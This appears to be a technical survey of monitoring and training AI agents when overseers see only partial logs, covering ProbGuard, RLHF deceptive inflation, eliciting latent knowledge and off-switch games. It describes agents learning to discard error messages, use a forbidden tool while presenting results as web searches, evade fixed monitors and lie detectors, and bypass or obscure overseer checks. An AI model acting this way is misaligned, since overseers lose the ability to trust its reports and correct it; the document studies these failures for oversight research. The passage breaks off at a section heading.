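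The 2021 monitor also learns when to reject its own predictions. For each prediction, it calculates how well the chosen answer fits the calibration cases and how poorly the other answer fits. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these two numbers tend to accompany errors. On the pendulum, the two-step monitor rejected 10% of all predictions, including 144 of its 158 errors. A person or some slower method has to deal with every rejected prediction, though about six in seven of them were correct.

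### The limit to deterministic systems

These results under partial observation cover only deterministic systems. Cairoli and colleagues call the nondeterministic case an open problem in their 2023 survey, because the hidden state is hard to work out from the measurements. An agent with free choices adds another difficulty, since even a known state doesn't have a single correct label.

Some later work relaxes parts of the limit. The verified monitors of van der Maas and Junges allow random moves between hidden states, but the probabilities of those moves must be known. They also note that shielding, which blocks unsafe actions in advance, has worked in fully observable models but has been studied less under partial observation. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal bounds on the error in the estimated state. It allows for disturbances but assumes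 known dynamics, bounded measurement noise and a ready-made estimator. Neither approach gives a guarantee for an agent that chooses its actions by an unknown rule, using facts the monitor can't see.

### Learning how an agent behaves

ProbGuard, a monitor for language-model agents, takes the agent's past behaviour as a guide to its future. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe the method, which works as follows:

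1. An expert defines the unsafe states and a few predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about the current state. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than ten minutes".
2. The program records runs of the agent and reduces each step to its list of yes-or-no answers.
3. It counts how often each list follows each other list and turns the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or 17%. The program adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.
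4. While the agent runs, the program calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this is below a threshold θ, the program stops the agent, calls a person or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

Step 3 produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the invoice agent usually looks up past payments before it pays. If 0.5% of invoices end in a duplicate payment when the agent does the lookup and 10% when it doesn't, a threshold of 0.95 triggers a warning whenever the agent skips the lookup, before it pays.

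The designer also has to choose how far ahead to look. If every invoice carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, the probability of staying safe is 99% over the next ten invoices and 37% over the next thousand. It is zero over an unlimited future, so the alarm would never stop. ProbGuard's basic calculation has no time limit, which suits household tasks that end. The version with a time limit makes more sense for an agent that processes invoices indefinitely.

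#### Warnings in driving

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard always warned first. They also checked how often it gave a warning in safe runs.

| Threshold θ | Average warning time, by scenario | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
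| 0.3 | 0.01–15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01–23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77–38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also flagged every safe run, so the alarm could not distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones. At the setting with no false alarms, the warning was 6 seconds or more in four scenarios and under a second in the other three. The shortest, 0.01 seconds, is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for one check. The false-alarm rate of zero is also based on safe runs from only six scenarios.

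#### Re-prompting a household agent

The language-model test used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to control a simulated household robot.

| Response to a warning | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Re-prompting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the baseline task completion. Stopping the agent at the lowest threshold instead resulted in about as many completed tasks but twice as many unsafe runs. An early warning is therefore more useful if the agent can still change its plan. However, at least 38% of re-prompted runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task.

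Wang and colleagues also guarantee that, with enough recorded runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is probably close to the true one. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the basic guarantee requires between 185 and 1,016 runs. A stronger one requires between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so their results don't come with the guarantee.

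### When the monitor can't see a safety fact

ProbGuard assumes that the monitor receives the agent's concrete states and can evaluate every predicate. In the household test, it can always check whether the stove is on. An overseer with a narrower view may not be able to make the equivalent check.

Suppose the invoice agent pays 30% of the duplicates it receives and all genuine invoices. If the monitor can see the duplicate flag, it calculates a risk of 30% for each duplicate and zero for each genuine invoice. With θ = 0.9, it raises an alarm for every duplicate and no genuine invoice. Without the flag, all invoices look the same and each gets the average risk of 3%, so no threshold separates the duplicates from the rest. The monitor never raises an alarm at θ = 0.9, and it raises one for every invoice at θ = 0.98.

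Even to learn the 3%, someone has to check a sample of past invoices by hand.

A missing predicate can also make the Markov chain inaccurate, because the next state may then depend on more than the current list of answers. If the log showed that a supplier had sent the same amount twice last week, that would be relevant to today's payment, but a chain with only the predicates "paid" and "held" would ignore it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of predicates can distort the probabilities and that the sampling guarantee doesn't cover this error. More recordings wouldn't correct it, because they would only make the estimates for the same wrong model more precise.

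The enzyme system shows that a monitor can still predict a violation when a variable is hidden, if that variable affects something the monitor can measure. The duplicate flag, however, affects the original log only through the agent's decision to pay or hold. To predict a violation, the overseer therefore needs evidence that arrives before the payment and that the agent doesn't control, such as the supplier's name and invoice number copied directly from the bill.

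### When behaviour changes after calibration

The calculation with 99 calibration cases depends on the new case being equally likely to have any rank. This requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. A new version of the language model, different instructions or a new mix of suppliers can break this condition. The monitor itself can also break it, because ProbGuard learns from runs recorded before deployment and its warnings are meant to change the agent's behavior afterwards.

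Suppose 1% of the calibration cases were handwritten invoices, and the prediction sets miss the right answer for half of them. If the overall error rate is 5%, the error rate for the other invoices is about 4.5%. If a new supplier then raises the share of handwritten invoices to 20%, the overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 14%, although the monitor still reports its sets as 95% reliable. The sampling guarantee for a Markov chain has the same weakness, because it applies only to the agent that produced the recordings.

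When Cairoli and colleagues increased the noise in the water-tank measurements, accuracy fell, but the monitor also rejected more of its own predictions. They suggest using a rise in rejections as a sign that something has changed.

The 2023 survey describes one repair, which is to reweight the calibration cases. Each case is weighted by how common its kind is now divided by how common it was before. Each handwritten invoice would get a weight of 20, and each other case about 0.8. This restores the guarantee if the weights are correct. However, 99 calibration cases would include only about one handwritten invoice, and that case would carry a fifth of the total weight.

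Reweighting also assumes that only the mix of observations has changed, and that the probability of a violation given each observation has stayed the same. The careful invoice agent produces logs with the same distribution as the agent that pays every duplicate and eight in nine genuine invoices. If an update turned the first agent into the second, every weight would be 1 and the calibration would stay the same, although 11.1% of payments would now be duplicates.

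Adaptive conformal methods instead adjust the error level as results come in. With a target of 5%, a simple version raises the level by 0.0005 after each prediction set that contained the right answer and lowers it by 0.0095 after each one that didn't. A lower level produces larger sets, which are more likely to contain the right answer. One miss cancels out 19 successes, so in the long run about one set in twenty misses, even if the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The guarantee covers only this long-run average, so the error rate can be much higher for a while after a sudden change.

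The adjustment also requires someone to find out the right answer after each prediction. If suppliers send credit notes, the answer can arrive up to 30 days late, and until then the monitor works with an outdated error level. With the original log, the answer never arrives, so the method cannot adapt.

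## What happens when an agent is trained on judgements made from a partial view

So far this report has taken the agent's policy as given, but people's judgements of an agent's work partly shape the policies of many agents. If those people read the same narrow log as the overseer, the gap between what they see and what the agent sees affects what it learns. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of runs and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that its runs score highly. Lang and colleagues work out what RLHF produces when the agent sees the full state but the evaluator who compares the runs sees only the traces.

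### How good a run looks

In their model, every state has a reward, and the return G of a run is the sum of its rewards. The evaluator wants a high return but can't see the run, so they do the following:

1. Read the trace.
2. Form a belief about which runs could have produced it.
3. Average the return over that belief. Call the result V(trace).
4. Choose between two traces, usually preferring the one with the higher V.

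The evaluator chooses trace o over trace o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the trace with the higher V.

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore looks for a function G̃ such that σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))) gives the probability of preferring run s to run s′. Since σ never gives the same output for two different inputs, enough comparisons force the differences to match:

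G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = V(obs(s)) − V(obs(s′))

If s′ is a fixed reference run, G̃(s) must equal V(obs(s)) plus a constant. The reward model has learned how good the run looks, which Lang and colleagues call G_obs. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the agent's runs, instead of J, the average of G. (This derivation assumes that each run always produces the same trace.)

For the invoice agent, suppose that paying a genuine invoice is worth 1, paying a duplicate costs 5 and holding an invoice is worth 0. An evaluator who believes that one payment in ten is a duplicate values the word "paid" at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The averages per invoice are:

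| Agent | How good it looks (J_obs) | How good it is (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: holds every duplicate | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Pays everything | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Training would turn the careful agent into one that pays every invoice. The careful agent scores lower because it pays fewer invoices and gets no credit for choosing the right ones.

Changing the evaluator's belief about how common duplicates are doesn't help. If the evaluator thinks that a share q of payments are duplicates, "paid" is worth 1 − 6q, so training produces an agent that pays everything if q is below one in six and holds everything if q is above it. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case in which no way of choosing between traces leads to the best policy.

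### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors over a policy's runs to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
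- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

The agent that pays every invoice shows deceptive inflation relative to the careful one. Each duplicate it pays looks 5.4 better than it is, so its average overestimation error is 0.54 per invoice, compared with zero for the careful agent.

Overjustification means giving up something of value to avoid looking bad. In the paper's illustration, a PhD student spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The invoice agent can overjustify by holding every payment. If the evaluator believes that 30% of payments are duplicates, every genuine payment looks 1.8 worse than it is. Holding them all avoids this misjudgement but reduces the agent's true value from 0.9 to 0.

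Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. An agent can show deceptive inflation simply because training reinforced whatever scored well. Deceptive inflation can also involve events the agent didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, an episode sometimes starts in a bad state by chance, and the trained policy takes a worse route from there because that route makes the bad start harder to recognise.

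### Why at least one failure must appear

Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs and π* one that maximises J. Lang and colleagues prove that π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*, under these conditions:

- Each state always produces the same observation.
- π_obs doesn't maximise J.
- π* doesn't maximise J_obs.

The proof uses the identity E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, which holds for any run because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaged over a policy's runs, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error therefore equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for π_obs than for π*, because π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J. So π_obs must have a higher average overestimation error than π* or a lower average underestimation error. In the first case, π_obs shows deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. In the second,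 it shows overjustification, because its J is also lower.

The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains the agent on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The result doesn't quantify how much value the agent loses, and it assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Training that stops early might leave the agent somewhere between the two policies.

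### Installing software

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, or −(5 + r) if the agent hides the failure, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. If CUDA installs successfully, the log shows it with either command. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let p_H be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure in that case.

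Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p_H is 50%. The policies then compare as follows:

| After the drivers | How good it is (J) | How good it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA, log normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that discards errors. The two ways of attempting CUDA look different only when the installation fails. A visible failure gives a total of 1 − 5 = −4, while silence looks like 1 − p_H(5 + r). Silence therefore looks better whenever

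p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the limit is 83%, so an evaluator who thinks silence means a hidden failure 80% of the time still rewards hiding. Stopping is so much better than a visible failure that even a small chance that the agent stopped makes silence the better result. A higher r, meaning a stronger dislike of hidden failures, lowers the limit, which is 20% when r is 20.

Extreme suspicion can also lead training to select a worse policy. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and p_H is 90%. The best policy is to stop, which is worth 1, but the resulting silence looks like −4.4 to the overseer. Training instead selects an attempt with normal logging, which is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5. This is overjustification, because the attempt will probably fail and its only advantage is that the log proves the agent hid nothing.

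When the chance of success is under one in three, stopping is the best policy, but training does not select it for any value of p_H. When an agent tries to install CUDA and discards errors, the log shows a success if the installation works and is the same as if the agent had stopped if it fails. Trying while discarding errors therefore looks better than stopping whenever success is possible.

In a second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for it. The default settings log only errors, so silence after Python could mean that NumPy installed correctly or that the agent never tried. A verbose option shows when the installation succeeds but clutters the log, which lowers the result's value to the evaluator by 1. If NumPy has a 50% chance of installing correctly, the best policy is to install it with the default settings. If the evaluator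 thinks silence has a more than 30% chance of meaning success, training selects an agent that stops after Python and still gets credit for NumPy. Below 30%, it selects one that uses the verbose option. Training never selects the default installation, because stopping produces the same log as a silent success without the risk of a visible error.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulation. They trained a reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices between all 28 pairs of possible runs, then calculated the best policy for that reward model. When they varied the evaluator's belief and the penalty, the CUDA policy changed exactly where the formula predicted, and the NumPy policy matched the prediction in all but four settings. The simulations test the mathematics and involve no language models or human evaluators, so they don't show how well the mathematical model describes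 people.

### Modelling the evaluator's belief

Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF treats the evaluator as someone who saw the whole run. The training program often has the full runs even though the evaluator doesn't. If it also knew the evaluator's belief, it could look for rewards that explain the choices given what the evaluator saw. Lang and colleagues tried this in the same simulations, with r set to 1:

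| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief after silence | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | log normally | discard errors | discard errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | stop | log normally | stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | default settings | stop | default settings |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | default settings | verbose option | default settings |

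Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the belief fixed three of them.

The remaining failure arises because the evaluator's choices don't fully determine the return function G. The evaluator's belief can be written as a matrix B with a row for each trace and a column for each run, so that B·G lists how good each trace looks. With enough comparisons, the choices determine B·G up to a constant. But if B·G′ = 0 for some other function G′, then G and G + G′ lead to the same choices. The set of all such G′ is the kernel of B, but only those that can arise by adding up rewards for individual states matter here. The feedback therefore determines G up to a constant and a member of this restricted set, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity.

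With the original invoice log and a 10% belief that the payment is a duplicate, the choices show only that "paid" is worth 0.4 more than "held". This fits the true values, 1 for a genuine payment and −5 for a duplicate. It also fits 0 for a genuine payment and 4 for a duplicate, because 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. An agent trained on those values would seek out duplicates, which makes it worse than the agent from ordinary RLHF, which doesn't prefer them. Lang and colleagues give an example with the same outcome. In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the choices can't show how the values of these two runs differ. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and the paper attributes its correct result to luck.

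#### When the ambiguity vanishes

The ambiguity disappears if different traces mix the hidden possibilities in sufficiently different proportions. Suppose the invoice log includes the program from earlier that flags duplicates and is wrong 5% of the time. An evaluator who assumes that the agent pays everything would put the chance of a duplicate at 68% for a flagged payment and 0.6% for an unflagged one. The evaluator's choices now reveal the values of two different mixtures, which gives two equations for the two unknown values. The reward model can then learn that duplicates cost 5, even though the evaluator was never certain that any particular payment was a duplicate.

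Rewards from other runs can sometimes determine the separate values of two outcomes that leave the same trace. In the NumPy task, stopping and silent success share a trace, so the feedback on that trace gives only their average value. But other runs pass through the same states and leave distinct traces, and the values of those traces determine the value of stopping. The value of silent success can then be found by subtraction.

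A designer will never know the evaluator's belief exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity vanishes, a sufficiently small error in B causes at most a proportional error in the return function, but the factor can be large. In one of their examples, an agent has two possible actions and the evaluator's signal identifies the right one two times in three. Under their bound for such cases, an error of size 0.01 in B shifts the estimated value of a policy by at most 18% of the size of G. If the signal were right only 55% of the time, the bound would be 200%, too large to be useful.

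It is also unclear where B would come from, since nobody holds a belief over every possible state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore models what the evaluator believes about a smaller set of features. It proves that the designer doesn't need the exact belief model, because a complete model that "covers" the true one allows the same inference. It proposes using large pretrained models to supply the features and the beliefs. Whether these would cover a real evaluator's beliefs depends on how pretrained models represent concepts internally, and the paper cites only indirect evidence about that.

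### If the evaluator knew the policy

The failure disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy, knows how the environment works and updates their belief perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J for every policy. In the invoice example, such an evaluator would value "paid" at 1 when judging the careful agent and at 0.4 when judging the agent that pays everything. The careful agent would score 0.9, higher than the other agent.

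In the original calculation, the evaluator believed that 10% of payments are duplicates. This was accurate for the agent that pays everything, but the evaluator wrongly applied the same belief to the careful agent. A well-calibrated evaluator can therefore still train the agent badly if their belief doesn't change with the agent's policy.

But the evaluator is trying to assess the policy. To know it, they would have to know how the agent treats duplicates they can't see, and the policy changes with every training update. An evaluator with that knowledge wouldn't need the log, because they could calculate the policy's expected return directly.

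### Asking the agent

Another possibility is to ask the agent about facts missing from the log, but it may not report what it knows. Christiano and colleagues call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a company trains a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Was this invoice a duplicate?" The company can reward correct answers only where someone can check them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two reporters that might result. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence.

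If a clerk checks invoices by comparing suppliers' names and invoice numbers, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on ordinary invoices. They differ when a supplier changes its name and sends an old bill again. The direct translator reports that the invoice is a duplicate, while the human simulator reports that it isn't, because the clerk wouldn't have noticed, so it can't help the company catch the duplicates its clerk misses.

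Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, and an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally, by the standard it was trained on, under every change in its circumstances.

One theorem concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the evaluator is a clerk who always marks duplicate invoices from renamed suppliers as genuine. An agent that reports honestly loses reward on those invoices. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because simulating the clerk scores higher.

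The other covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honesty and simulation then earn the same reward in training, so a training method that selects only on that reward may produce either. The paper's example is an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are correct, the agent may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and so misjudge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

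The second theorem shows that simulation is possible, not that it is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents based on something other than their answers, such as their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so a real system could be harder to question than their model suggests.

A preference that favours the honest reporter is hard to find. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see, so they should vary less. But a dishonest reporter can use the internal state as a random seed to pick some possible world that fits the observations, so that its answers vary as required without being true.

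*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the current oversight is. At deployment, it asks the model for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond any evaluator it encountered in training. According to Friedl and colleagues' second theorem, correct feedback can't guarantee that kind of generalisation.

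### Tests on language models

Recent experiments have trained language models on incomplete judgements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, had small models answer questions by searching for information. The models also had a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended on the final answer, not on how the model found it. The table shows how often the agents used the forbidden tool.

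| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Rewarded for the outcome only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| With a fixed monitor that reads the whole run | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| With a monitor that is trained alongside the agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models hardly used the tool at first, but after outcome-only training they used it almost every time. In 5–15% of cases they also presented the result as coming from an ordinary web search. In Li and colleagues' role-playing task, however, the share of deceptive answers rose from 88% to 93% for Gemma-3-4B and fell from 69% to 31% for Qwen3-8B. These figures don't support their statement that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks.

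The third row shows that a fuller view isn't enough by itself. The fixed monitor read the whole run, but the agents still learned to get past it. Li and colleagues explain that an agent tries many wordings during training, and once the monitor misses one, the reward makes that wording more common. With another fixed monitor, deception in the role-playing task fell and then rose sharply.

The proposed method also trains the monitor, which must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A program checks that the quotations appear in the run, and a separate language model judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. If the accusation is confirmed, the agent receives a penalty larger than anything it can gain by cheating. After training, the agents stopped using the tool and answered 38–47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16–33% before training. A smaller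 model, Qwen2.5-3B, worked equally well as a monitor for Qwen3-8B.

The method depends heavily on the verifier. When Li and colleagues removed the check on quotations, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded accusations, and the agents used the forbidden tool 99.9% of the time. The method also needs a monitor that can read everything relevant, since a monitor trained on the original invoice log would have no evidence to quote.

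Delaying the judgement can narrow the gap between what the agent and its overseer know, without closing it. *RLHS* (2025) trained Llama-2-7b, a small language model, as a shopping assistant. When customers rated it immediately, it learned to deceive them about products' features. When they rated it after learning more about the product they had bought, but not about the alternatives, it withheld information instead. In one conversation, a customer asked for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant described one for $950 and didn't mention the prices of the other two. A customer who bought it could check the racks, but not whether the price was the lowest.

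*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) finds that adding a lie detector to training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector in that work responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but it also relied on misleading cues, and the researchers wrote an answer by hand that exploited them. An agent in training can find such answers by trial and error, and it earns a reward for each one that gets past the detector.

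## When a better-informed agent should act, ask or show what it knows

In the last section, training rewarded agents for how their work looked, so they could end up pursuing something other than what the overseer wanted. Now suppose the agent wants exactly what the overseer wants, so any remaining problem must come from the difference in what they see. Game theorists model this case by giving both players the same payoff. A pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the overseer, is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff.

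### Acting or asking

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that can act at once, ask the overseer first, or switch itself off. If it asks, the overseer either approves the action or switches the agent off. Asking carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round.

In the paper's File Deletion Game, the overseer wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the overseer knows which. The agent has code that suits only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs:

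| Overseer's version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

Suppose the agent always asks. On version 1.0, the overseer expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. On version 2.0, they expect (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 and approve. The expected payoff of always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = +1.

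The players do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The overseer still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = +7/4. This is the only optimal pair of strategies. The agent bypasses the off switch half the time, although it shares the overseer's goal and the overseer makes no mistakes. Asking about legacy code too would lower the payoff, because the overseer can't tell the requests apart and would refuse legacy code on 1.0, where it works, and approve it on 2.0, where it doesn't.

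Garber and colleagues also prove that if the overseer sees everything the agent sees, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always asks. If the agent sees everything the overseer sees, there is an optimal pair in which the agent never asks. Both results hold even if neither player sees the full state. The player who sees more can work out what the other would have decided, so letting that player decide alone loses nothing.

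The invoice agent sees both the log and the duplicate flag, so if it shares the overseer's goal, it never needs to ask. With the payoffs from the last section, an agent that decides alone earns 0.9 per invoice. If the agent had to request approval for every invoice, an overseer who can't see the flag could do no better than approve them all, which earns 0.4 per invoice.

### Why better information can mean fewer requests

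It would be natural to expect an agent to ask more often as the overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can ask less. In their example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely:

| Overseer's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the overseer sees only the first digit of the version. In the optimal pair, the agent always asks, and the overseer approves only on 2.0. The payoff is 6/6 = 1.

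If the overseer sees the full version number, they can approve code B on 1.1 and still refuse it on 1.0. But this rule is bad for code A, because it blocks A on 1.0, where A is worth +1, and allows A on 1.1, where A is worth -2. The agent therefore runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The payoff rises to 8/6, compared with 7/6 if the agent asked about both.

Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less often. In another example, an agent offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but can harm experts. If the agent can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks unless there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few. If it also asked when there were some or many, an expert could block the fix when there are many bugs, where it helps.

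Extra information makes new combinations of cases possible, and the best new combination may need more or fewer requests. A request also carries information. In the File Deletion Game, an overseer who knows the agent's policy can infer from any request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues find the same effects when the overseer makes no such inference, so it isn't the whole explanation. For an overseer who ignores what requests imply, extra information can even lower the payoff, which never happens in optimal play.

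The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of whether a change in monitoring has worked. If a company improves the overseer's dashboard and the agent then makes fewer requests, the agent may be avoiding oversight or cooperating better.

### Limited and unlimited messages

If the agent's request can include a message reporting everything it observed, there is again an optimal pair in which it always asks. In the File Deletion Game, the message only needs to be "legacy" or "modern". The overseer then approves only code that suits their version, and the payoff rises from +7/4 to (3 + 5)/4 = +2.

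With too few messages, communication can have the opposite effect. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised from 3 to 4.5 because at 3 the agent would do equally well by asking about everything. All twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Overseer's computer | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| X | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| Y | −30 | −30 | 4.5 |
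| Z | 30 | 30 | 30 |

- With no messages, the agent always asks and the overseer approves only on computer Z. The payoff is 7.5.
- With two possible messages, the agent uses one for code 1 and one for code 2, and runs code 3 without asking. The payoff is 9.875. To ask about code 3 as well, the agent would have to reuse one of the messages, which would lower the payoff to 9.75.
- With three messages, the agent always asks again, and the payoff is 10.375.

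Allowing more messages never lowers the best possible payoff, but in this example the share of cases in which the agent asks goes from 100% to 67% and back to 100% as messages are added. Garber and colleagues show that a single extra message can make an agent that always asked almost stop asking. A designer who wants informative approval requests should therefore include enough detail for the overseer to tell apart every case that matters. A form with two tick boxes may be worse for oversight than a free-text field or no form at all.

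### When hiding information helps the overseer

An agent can also influence what the overseer sees. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give the overseer a strictly more informative view. Deleting a line from a log is an example.

A shared goal often leads the agent to reveal more. In one example, the agent installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The overseer then decides whether to run an experiment that gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the average reward would be −0.5, so the overseer doesn't run the experiment. With a log, the overseer runs it only if the installation succeeded, which raises the average reward to 0.5. The optimal agent therefore turns logging on, unlike the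 agent in the last section that learned to discard error messages.

An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what its overseer observes. But Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an agent that shares the overseer's goals might do so.

**Passing on what it knows.** An overseer lists the available versions of CUDA and picks one to install. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the other software, and it can influence the choice only by hiding versions from the list. Its best option is to hide the incompatible ones. It wouldn't need to if it could message the overseer, though Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

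An agent can have a reason to mislead its overseer when it needs to learn what they want. For example, an overseer might be choosing between two computers for a job, and the agent will later make many such choices on their behalf. The agent needs to know whether the overseer prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, but the choice won't reveal this if both computers are ordinary. The agent can disguise one as a graphics machine and watch which the overseer picks. It has no reason to do this if the overseer can simply state the preference.

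**Preventing mistakes.** An overseer must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The agent can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, using the same function σ as the model of the evaluator in the last section. With β = 1, the expected payoffs are:

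- summary: 4 × σ(4) = 3.93
- manual: ½ × 1 × σ(1) + ½ × 7 × σ(7) = 3.86

With the manual, the overseer picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the difference is only 1. With the summary, they act on the average difference of 4 and are wrong 2% of the time. This result depends on the model of human error, which Emmons and colleagues didn't test on people.

#### Judging the whole policy

Hiding a version from the CUDA list looks like interference when considered alone. But if the overseer knows that the agent hides exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, by comparing what the overseer could learn under each policy if they knew the agent was following it.

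They prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the agent's policy doesn't interfere in this sense. If a policy does interfere, the agent can switch to a more informative one with the same effects on the world. The overseer can then add noise to the better observations until they match the old ones, and act as before, so the payoff doesn't fall.

The theorem assumes an overseer who adapts perfectly to the agent's policy. An overseer who just picks their favourite computer, or who misreads manuals, doesn't adapt this way. In both examples, the agent's best policy interferes by either definition.

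#### Why an overseer who knows the policy stays calibrated

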